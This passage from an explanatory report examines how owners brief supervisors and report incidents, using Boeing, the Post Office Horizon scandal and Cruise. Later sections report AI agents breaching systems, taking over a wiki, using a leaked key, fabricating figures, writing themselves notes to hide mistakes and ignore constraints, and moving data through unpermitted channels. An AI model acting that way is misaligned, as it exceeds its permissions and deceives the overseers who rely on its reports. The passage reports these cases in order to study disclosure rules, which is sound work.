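An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped, but it didn't work on most of the fleet because Boeing had mistakenly tied it to an optional cockpit display. Boeing had known this since 2017 but didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the crash.

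In early November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cut-out switches. A few days later, it told the airlines about MCAS. The next month, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off. The crew used the cut-out switches, as the bulletin instructed. But the engines were still near take-off power, and at that speed the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew turned the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that it was a cause, but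 said the investigators should also have included the crew's handling of thrust and trim.

The second crash shows that telling supervisors about a dangerous function is no substitute for making it safe. The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew and reached for the right switches, but they had very little time. In 2020, the FAA required changes that went much further than a bulletin. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Pilots must also practise in a simulator.

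### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, and improved its compliance. In May 2024, the department found that Boeing had not met its compliance obligations (ch-aviation). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected a plea deal that December, and the two sides reached a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice). Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, and can choose its own compliance consultant instead of an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025).

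O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to reject it. An appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families then asked the full court to review the ruling (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). No trial has tested the evidence against Boeing, so the most reliable account of what it withheld is still the set of facts it accepted in 2021.

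### Hidden access to Post Office accounts

Subpostmasters run local Post Office branches in the UK. From 1999 they used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, they compared the branch's cash and stock with Horizon's figures, and the Post Office required them to make up any shortfall. They were in effect supervising the branch's accounts, but they could neither see how Horizon produced its figures nor record a dispute on the screen.

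In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court case *Bates v Post Office* that the original version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its replacement also had many bugs in its early years. Bugs had created false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and some inserted transactions looked as if someone in the branch had made them. The Post Office had publicly denied that remote alteration was possible, and admitted it only during the litigation.

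Notes from a 2010 meeting show that some Post Office and Fujitsu staff understood the problem. They were discussing a bug that had caused discrepancies at about 60 branches. One proposed repair was to change the branches' figures, and the notes record a concern about the "moral implications" of doing so without telling the branches. They also record a concern about the effect on court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's data.

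A hypothetical £2,000 shortfall shows how this secrecy affects a careful subpostmaster. At first, they think a miscount is the most likely cause, followed by a wrongly keyed sale and then theft by an assistant. Recounting the cash rules out a miscount, and checking every receipt rules out a keying mistake. The table compares a subpostmaster who believes Horizon is never wrong with one who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it is wrong.

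| Possible cause | Horizon trusted: before checks | Horizon trusted: after checks | Horizon suspected: before checks | Horizon suspected: after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounted cash | 60% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Keying mistake | 30% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Theft by an assistant | 10% | 100% | 9% | 47% |
| Fault in Horizon | 0% | 0% | 10% | 53% |

With each careful check, the first subpostmaster becomes more convinced that an innocent assistant is a thief, and ends up certain of it. Post Office investigators who trusted Horizon could reason the same way, but their remaining suspect was the subpostmaster.

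About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024.

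A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams concluded that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Fujitsu employees also knew about the bugs.

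That volume deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. The other five cover events from Horizon's beginnings onwards and will appear together. Williams (2026) explained on 8 July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that four of them are so closely linked that readers need them side by side. The five volumes were still some months away then, and had not appeared by the end of November. Rowe adds that police are concentrating on 15 suspects. The police commander had estimated that, with 210 investigators, files for charging decisions could be ready by late 2027 or early 2028, but the team has 135.

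### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts also start by assuming that the computer is right. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly (Law Society of Ireland, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended repealing the section. Since its repeal, courts have presumed that machines, including computers, were in order at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary (IALS (2020)).

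A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. But the error logs, bug lists and records of remote access belong to the owner, which may also be the prosecutor, as the Post Office was. An owner that conceals faults therefore makes the presumption harder to rebut. In a House of Lords debate on 10 March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

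Reform has been slow. In the Ministry of Justice's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the government accepted that Horizon had exposed the presumption's limits and asked for evidence by 15 April 2025 on changing it. According to Parallel Parliament, peers debated an amendment in February 2026 to abolish the presumption and make prosecutors reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. The government preferred to change court procedure, which Kidron called a "quick fix" that did not quite deal with the presumption.

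The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that its members approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. The draft rules are meant to make parties comply with existing law on evidence from computer systems, so they would probably leave the presumption in place. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not include the draft rules.

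The rule committee worried that having to prove in every case that a computer worked properly could have severe consequences. This is a serious objection, because prosecutors rely on phone records, breath-test machines and bank statements every day, and few defendants dispute them. Supporters of reform point to stricter rules abroad. In the March debate, a peer described a letter from the minister saying that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols and France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered (Parallel Parliament). Courts in both countries still function, though that doesn't show how often the rules catch a faulty system.

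A narrower duty would avoid most of the cost. When a defendant disputes a computer's output, the law could require the prosecution to hand over a list of the system's known faults and the record of who had changed the relevant data. A manufacturer of breath-test machines could prepare the list once and reuse it. In a Horizon case, these two documents would have given the defence something to investigate.

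### Overload and security

Owners have reasonable arguments for leaving out some details. Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice-president, told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information, and that a pilot might fly a million miles and see such a failure once. Boeing maintained that the existing procedure for a runaway tail motor would work whatever the cause.

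A procedure that works whatever the cause of a fault helps only if the crew recognise that it applies. The best evidence that pilots can manage without knowing about MCAS is the Lion Air crew who reached Jakarta safely, as they had never heard of it. But they had a third pilot to help, and the next crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and did not find the solution. Boeing could have described what a faulty MCAS activation looks like in a short paragraph, so the risk of overloading pilots with information is a weak reason for leaving it out altogether.

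The risk of overloading supervisors is a better reason to be selective about what to tell them. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often fail to improve people's decisions, and a supervisor with a minute per claim can't consult a long manual. Suppose the insurer's vendor has a list of 300 known defects, five of which cause 140 of the system's 200 monthly errors. The insurer should teach those five and make the rest searchable. It should also teach a rare defect if the harm would be great and the supervisor could prevent it, as was the case with MCAS.

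Security is a good reason to withhold some details. An insurer shouldn't publish the exact score at which it investigates a claim for fraud, and may not want every supervisor to know it either, since one of them could sell it. But supervisors can know that a function exists without knowing how to exploit it. Subpostmasters needed to know that Fujitsu staff could change their accounts, when staff had done so and how to ask for the record. Telling them this would not have required sharing any passwords, and knowing that remote access existed would have been little use to a thief who couldn't get into Fujitsu's network.

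Withholding information out of fear of losing customers or court cases differs from withholding it for technical reasons, because it protects the owner at the expense of the people relying on the system. The 2010 notes mix the two kinds of reason, which makes the fear easy to miss. An owner can guard against acting on it by having someone outside the sales and legal departments decide what to withhold from supervisors and record why.

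### What a supervisor's briefing should contain

A briefing should cover five kinds of information. The examples for the insurer are invented.

| Information | Example from Boeing or Horizon | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that can act without the supervisor | MCAS moves the tail when no pilot has asked it to | The system closes claims after 30 days without documents |
| Who else can change the system or its data | Fujitsu staff can insert transactions into branch accounts | The vendor's engineers can edit claims, and each edit shows their name |
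| Known faults | The sensor disagreement alert doesn't work on most aircraft | The system misreads handwritten dates |
| Recent changes | MCAS now works at low speed and moves the tail about four times as far | New storm-damage rules took effect on Monday |
| Conditions in which it fails | One bad sensor can set off MCAS | The system gets 7.5% of storm claims wrong, and about 0.6% of others |

Each entry in the list of known failures should describe what the supervisor would see and what to do about it. "The system misreads handwritten dates" is less useful than "if a refusal cites a late claim and the form is handwritten, check the date yourself." With an entry like the second, supervisors can use their limited time to check the decisions most likely to be wrong.

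The insurer should use the vendor's change log to update the briefing before a change takes effect. It should tell supervisors about a serious fault on the day it discovers the fault, whether or not it must also report it to a regulator. The people who know the faults best may work for a different company from the supervisors, as Fujitsu's engineers did, so the contract should require the vendor to share its list of faults and report every use of remote access.

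To test whether the briefing improves diagnosis, the insurer can give it to half of the supervisors a month before the rest. During that month, it can plant errors that the listed faults would produce and ask both groups for the right decision and the cause of the error. Asking about the cause matters because a supervisor who corrects a misread date but blames the customer will fix that claim and let the fault continue.

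No owner knows every fault, so supervisors also need someone to whom they can report symptoms the briefing doesn't explain. At the insurer, this should be an engineer who can read the system's logs and will compare the report with other supervisors' reports. Many subpostmasters who rang the Post Office's helpline about shortfalls later said staff had told them nobody else was having the problem.

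## Reporting incidents to regulators and the public

A subpostmaster who heard that no other branch had shortfalls had good reason to look for the cause in their own branch. Similarly, regulators and the public may infer that a whole system is safe when its owner reports no incidents, but the owner would also report none if it were hiding them.

### What a year without reports is worth

Suppose an unsafe system has an incident in a given year with probability 0.8, and a safe one with probability 0.1. A regulator initially thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

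If the owner reports every incident, the chance of a year without a report is 0.2 for an unsafe system and 0.9 for a safe one. After such a year, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the system is unsafe at

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 ÷ 0.55 = 18%.

Now suppose the owner reports only one incident in ten. An unsafe system then produces a report with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the chance of a year without one is 0.92. For a safe system it is 0.99. The same calculation gives

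(0.5 × 0.92) ÷ (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.46 ÷ 0.955 = 48%.

| Share of incidents the owner reports | Chance of no report if unsafe | Chance of no report if safe | Probability of being unsafe after a year without reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Half | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| One in ten | 92% | 99% | 48% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If owners report only one in ten incidents, the regulator would need about 20 years without a report to lower its estimate to 18%, and few owners keep the same system that long. The bigger danger is that the regulator wrongly assumes owners report every incident. Its estimate would then be 18% after the first year, when it should be 48%.

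If owners of safe and unsafe systems report the same share of their incidents, a report raises the probability that the system is unsafe to 89%, however small that share is. But owners of unsafe systems have more to hide. If they report one incident in ten while owners of safe systems report all of theirs, a report lowers the probability to 44%, and a year without one leaves it at about 51%. A regulator who treats the owners with the most reports as the most dangerous could then penalise the safer ones.

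### Cruise's crash report

An owner can also report an incident but leave out the most important part. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Engineers hired by Cruise found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Its software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The other driver caused the first collision, but regulators most needed to know about the dragging, because it was the system's own failure and other Cruise cars with the same software could have repeated it.

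Cruise's staff did not yet know about the dragging when they gave their first statement to the press. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew, including some who were about to brief officials. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself", assuming officials would ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, according to findings Cruise later published.

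That afternoon Cruise filed the one-day crash report that NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, requires. The report must include a written description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's description left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written description in its next report, ten days after the crash. These details come from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report, at General Motors' urging, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*.

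On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told the department about the dragging when they met. Cruise then paused driving across the country, recalled its software in November and dismissed nearly a quarter of its employees. Its chief executive left. In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over the incomplete reports.

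Two months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, it had to pay $500,000, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement.

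Cruise had also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its conduct. After interviewing 88 employees and contractors and reviewing over 200,000 documents, the firm concluded that the evidence to date did not establish that anyone intended to deceive regulators in the oral briefings. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Managers were so keen to correct early news stories blaming their car for the whole accident that they left out what the car did after the collision.

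The firm's finding is compatible with the later criminal admission, because the finding covers the briefings and the admission covers the written report. But Smith gives some reasons to treat the finding with caution. Quinn Emanuel's clients also included General Motors, the firm's report contains almost nothing about General Motors' role, and some employees were unavailable for interview. Smith thinks the evidence that Cruise misled the public is much stronger. Cruise decided not to update its first press statement after learning it was incomplete, and its head of communications said the company had no obligation to share anything with the press.

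NHTSA received an incomplete written account, whatever Cruise's staff intended. Intent matters in deciding whom to punish, but a rule that the first written report must open with the worst known harm would have prevented the omission without requiring anyone to judge motives.

### AI incidents in securities filings

Investors eventually learned what the affair cost when General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla found in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that AI incidents can rarely be traced in a company's filings. They matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news coverage, to 21 companies listed in the US. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each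 incident.

| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Seven incidents, or 2.3%, were traceable, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 4.6%. Three involved General Motors, two Meta, one Tesla and one Zillow. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. Only 84 of the 278 general warnings covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm in the incident. A typical reader would learn that a company's AI might cause some kind of trouble, but would not learn that an incident had already happened.

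The search seems to have missed little. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure that the search had missed. The split between the first two rows of the table is less reliable, because a second coder classified all three legal cases differently. The number of traceable incidents is between five and seven, depending on how one classifies those cases.

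A company may leave an incident out of its filings for reasons other than concealment. Under US securities law, disclosure generally depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, and a wrongful arrest or a dangerous chatbot answer may cost a company the size of Alphabet almost nothing. The company may also have discussed the incident on its website or in an earnings call, which the study did not cover. In 14 cases the company had only hosted somebody else's content or system, and in eight its link to the incident was weaker still. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents to investors in those years, and nearly all of these incidents were already in the news.

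The study therefore shows that filings are a poor place to look for AI incidents, whatever the companies' motives. If 2.3% of incidents appear in filings, a year with no incident in the filings lowers the probability that the system in the earlier example is unsafe only from 50% to 49.6%. The study can't measure how many incidents companies keep out of public view, because its database contains only incidents that became public.

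A regulator can use the same method to estimate what share of incidents an owner reports. It could collect incidents from hospitals, police, customers and journalists, and count how many the owner had already reported. If the owner had reported 5 out of 20, its estimated reporting rate would be 25%. The true rate is probably lower, because the incidents outsiders can find are also the hardest for an owner to hide.

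### Reporting laws in Europe and the United States

Securities law protects investors, so lawmakers who want reports of harm to other people have had to write separate rules. The table compares the main rules for AI.

| Rule | What an owner must report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
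| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice, for the most powerful general-purpose models | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | EU AI Office | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| California's SB 53, for frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or a public-safety authority in the 24-hour cases | 1 January 2026 |
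| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State government | Start of 2027 |

*Article 73* places the duty on the system's provider. The European Commission published draft guidance on it in September 2025, and Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duty to the two dates in the table, when Article 14's rules on human oversight also take effect.

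The EU has tried to limit duplicate reports. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, banks and other financial firms need to file an AI Act report only when an incident affects fundamental rights, such as when a lending system discriminates, because they already report major computer failures under a separate law. In American cybersecurity, which lacks such limits, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026).

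The code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI and other developers have signed it to show how they will comply with Article 55. The code sensibly lets developers report an incident before they can fully explain it. After the first report, they send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

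Owners without a binding deadline tend not to report an incident until they have finished investigating it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a comparison of reporting rules, describes two cases. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, in an email to a general public inbox, and later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

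A shorter deadline helps only if the incident falls within the rule. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- theft of, or tampering with, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

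New York and California define a reportable incident in essentially the same way, but New York allows only a fifth as much time to report one, so its regulators will learn of the same few incidents sooner. Fischer and Presta found that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment had clearly met the definition by 30 November 2026.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident has a similar gap. OpenAI reported the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the Act required it to, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The definition is an even worse fit for a spring 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, since this was neither clearly a security breach nor a serious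 harm (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes two proposals that were before Congress in September. One would make companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it does any harm. The other would require them to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the commerce secretary demand the evidence. Neither had become law by the end of November.

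Until Congress acts, an American owner may have to report an incident under an older law. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people about leaks of certain personal data. But a company that sees its system behave alarmingly in testing may not have to tell anyone if no data leaks, no customer is injured and investors are unaffected.

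Vague or narrow definitions also let owners avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers, under unclear NHTSA rules, denied that faults were related to safety, although one later recalled cars for the same faults. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

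### OpenAI's disclosure criteria

OpenAI's reporting rules now cover behaviour that most of these laws leave out. The company had known about the German wiki but did not disclose it. It later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. After journalists revealed the episode, OpenAI promised criteria for such cases, which it published on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

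The reporting criteria cover unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, whether they occur in training, testing or public use. An incident qualifies even if it did no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case of unexpected model behaviour, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. They aim to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*).

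The first six cases involved unreleased models or training runs. In two, models wrote themselves instructions while summarising their progress on a task, such as to disregard their constraints, hide mistakes or invent missing data. Another model, looking for earnings figures, found and used somebody's leaked access key, then made the figures up when it still couldn't find them. In the other three, models moved files or messages through websites and software repositories that they had no permission to use for that purpose. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) gives more detail.

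These reports are useful because they describe near misses and warning signs, which companies would not have to disclose under a law that requires reports only after injuries. Companies that run similar models can check whether their own have learned to leave themselves such instructions.

The reports are much less useful for judging how safe OpenAI's models are. The company said they did not cover all known cases or show how often such behaviour occurs. The earliest case dated from October 2025, almost a year before OpenAI published it. OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software (CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*). Since nobody outside the company knows what share of cases it publishes, a month without a new report is weak evidence that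 nothing happened.

OpenAI could fix much of this by also publishing each quarter how many cases employees flagged and how many it decided not to publish. If employees flagged 60 cases and the company published six, outsiders would at least know to ask about the other 54.

The deadlines are also weakest for the most important cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the track for complex cases, which has no time limit. A short first notice within a few days, followed by an explanation, would suit such cases better.

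Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that expanding existing transparency laws would be a more durable solution. OpenAI can change its criteria at any time, and a competitor that publishes nothing may look safer. OpenAI described its framework as a first step towards common standards and plans to work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*).

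### Public and confidential reports

Making every report public would help outsiders, but it could reduce the number of reports. People who expect to be fined, sued or fired for admitting a mistake have good reason not to report it. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics who make or see a mistake can report it to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation, removes the details that would identify the reporter and warns airlines and officials about the hazard. The FAA can punish people, but it cannot use the report for enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten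 days.

The scheme dates from the mid-1970s and has received over two million reports, including information about hazards unavailable from any other source. Most of these reports would not appear in a system limited to accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a rule limited to serious injuries would have missed nearly all of them.

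Copying ASRS does not guarantee the same result. American railways have a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and their staff have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting schemes.

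Exposing companies to a regulator may also improve their behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because it deterred careless practices. A purely confidential scheme would lose some of that benefit. It would also leave the public unable to tell a safe system from one whose failures only the regulator knows about.

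The argument that punishment discourages candour is strongest for individuals reporting their own mistakes or near misses, and much weaker for a company that has injured someone. A pilot may be the only person who knows about a near miss, while a company's employees, records and victims could usually reveal what happened. The company also decides whether to keep running the system, so other people may get hurt while it stays silent.

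Regulators can reduce the conflict by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself. Suppose that reporting a fault would cost the insurer £200,000 in refunds and lost customers, and that a hidden fault has a 10% chance of being discovered. An insurer that cared only about money would hide the fault unless being caught cost it more than £2 million. If inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50%, that threshold would fall to £400,000. If the chance stayed at 10% but confidentiality reduced the cost of reporting to £50,000, the threshold would be £500,000. Lawmakers can therefore encourage reporting through better detection or more protection for insurers that report, as well as through larger fines.

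Cruise's criminal fine fits this principle, since prosecutors charged the company over its false report, not the crash. But $500,000 is little for a company backed by General Motors. Losing its permits was a far more serious penalty, and other owners are more likely to remember it.

Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because the two call for opposite designs. An owner's staff should therefore have a confidential channel to a body that cannot punish them, while the owner must report serious incidents to a regulator that can punish it. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the briefings, so many people could have used a confidential channel. The body that receives confidential reports should publish anonymised accounts of the hazards. It should not treat the number of reports as a measure of danger, because the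 number may rise only because people have become more willing to report.

### Choices a reporting procedure must settle

An owner should write its reporting procedure before it has an incident, when nobody yet knows whom a report would embarrass. The table lists the main choices, with possible answers for the insurer.

| Choice | Mistake to avoid | Possible rule for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Waiting until someone suffers serious harm | Any fault that wrongly refuses 20 or more claims, any action outside the system's permissions, and near misses of either kind |
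| Who decides | Leaving it to people whose results would suffer | A safety officer outside sales and legal, to whom any employee can refer a case |
| When the clock starts | Starting it when the investigation ends | When the first employee learns of the incident, with a first notice within three working days |
| Who receives the report | Writing to a general inbox | A named person at the regulator and at each affected organisation, who confirms receipt |
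| What the first notice contains | Relying on a video or data file to reveal the worst fact | The worst known harm first, in writing, then what the system did and what is still unknown |
| How to correct it | Leaving an earlier statement in place | A correction to everyone who received the earlier version, including journalists |
| How to treat staff | Punishing people for reporting their own mistakes | No discipline for an honest report, but discipline for hiding an incident |
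| What the public sees | Publishing only selected cases | Quarterly numbers of incidents flagged, reported and published |

The threshold in the first row is the hardest to set. The insurer's system makes 200 wrong decisions a month, and if the insurer reported each one separately, the regulator would soon stop reading the reports. The insurer can report ordinary errors as a monthly rate and reserve incident reports for errors that share a cause, do unusual harm or involve the system acting without permission. It should also file a report when it isn't sure whether an error meets the threshold, because the person deciding will often have an interest in reading the rule narrowly.

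The insurer should publish its quarterly incident numbers even when they are zero. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had no incidents, didn't look for any or chose not to report them. A signed statement that there were none removes some of this doubt, because a named manager has to check first and would be responsible if the statement were false.

Finally, the insurer can test the procedure with a yearly drill. The safety officer invents an incident, gives the details to a junior employee and records how long the first notice takes to reach the person who would send it to the regulator. The officer should include one embarrassing fact and check whether the final draft still includes it.

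## Changing a system's behaviour without spoiling the evidence about it

An insurer that reports a fault to its regulator will also want to correct it. The correction makes some of the insurer's evidence out of date, because its planted-error tests, intervention log and incident counts all describe the system before the change. If the insurer adjusts the system carelessly, it can fix one fault and cause another that nobody is looking for. It can also dishonestly adjust the system to improve the test results without fixing the fault.

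### Four ways to adjust a system

| Adjustment | Example at the insurer | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Code fix | Engineers correct the program that reads dates | Other functions that relied on the old behaviour |
| Threshold | The system flags claims at a lower fraud score | The balance between misses and false alarms |
| Standing instructions | The insurer tells a language model to write friendlier letters | Any of the model's answers, including its decisions |
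| Further training | The vendor retrains the model on last year's corrected claims | Abilities that nobody meant to change |

Code fixes are usually the easiest to check, because engineers can find the functions that use the changed lines. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives before each user's request. An owner can rewrite it in minutes, but one new sentence may affect any answer. Further training alters a great many of the model's internal numbers at once, and nobody can tell by reading them how else the model's behaviour has changed.

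Changing a threshold has a less predictable effect on the supervisor than on the system, so it is riskier than changing a single number may seem. Suppose 200 of 10,000 head scans show a bleed, and a hospital's tool flags 190 of them along with 980 healthy scans. The vendor then lowers the threshold, and the tool flags 196 bleeds and 1,960 healthy scans, so the share of correct flags falls from 16% to 9%. If the radiologist tires of false flags and confirms 90% of the correctly flagged bleeds instead of 95%, the number of confirmed bleeds falls from about 180 to 176, even though the tool misses fewer. Owners may also be tempted to disable a function that reacts too often, as Uber did when it turned off emergency braking in a self-driving test car to avoid erratic stops.

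### Repairing a fault or removing its sign

Suppose the insurer's system misreads handwritten dates and refuses valid claims as late. Engineers could correct the date reader, or they could instruct the system not to mention dates in its refusal letters. The instruction would stop the complaints about wrong dates but not the wrongful refusals. It would be worse than doing nothing, because supervisors who had learned to check the date whenever a handwritten claim was refused as late could no longer use the letters to tell which refusals to check.

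To find out whether a change is a real repair, the insurer should test the cause of the fault instead of counting complaints, because a repair should also work on cases that nobody has complained about. It could handwrite 100 new claims with known dates and check how many the system reads and decides correctly.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble repairing its chatbot Grok in July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model, according to Maginative. That same month, xAI found that its new Grok 4, when asked for an opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead, as Willison (2025) recorded. The instruction may have worked, but it left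 the model itself unchanged, so the old habit could return whenever the model failed to follow it.

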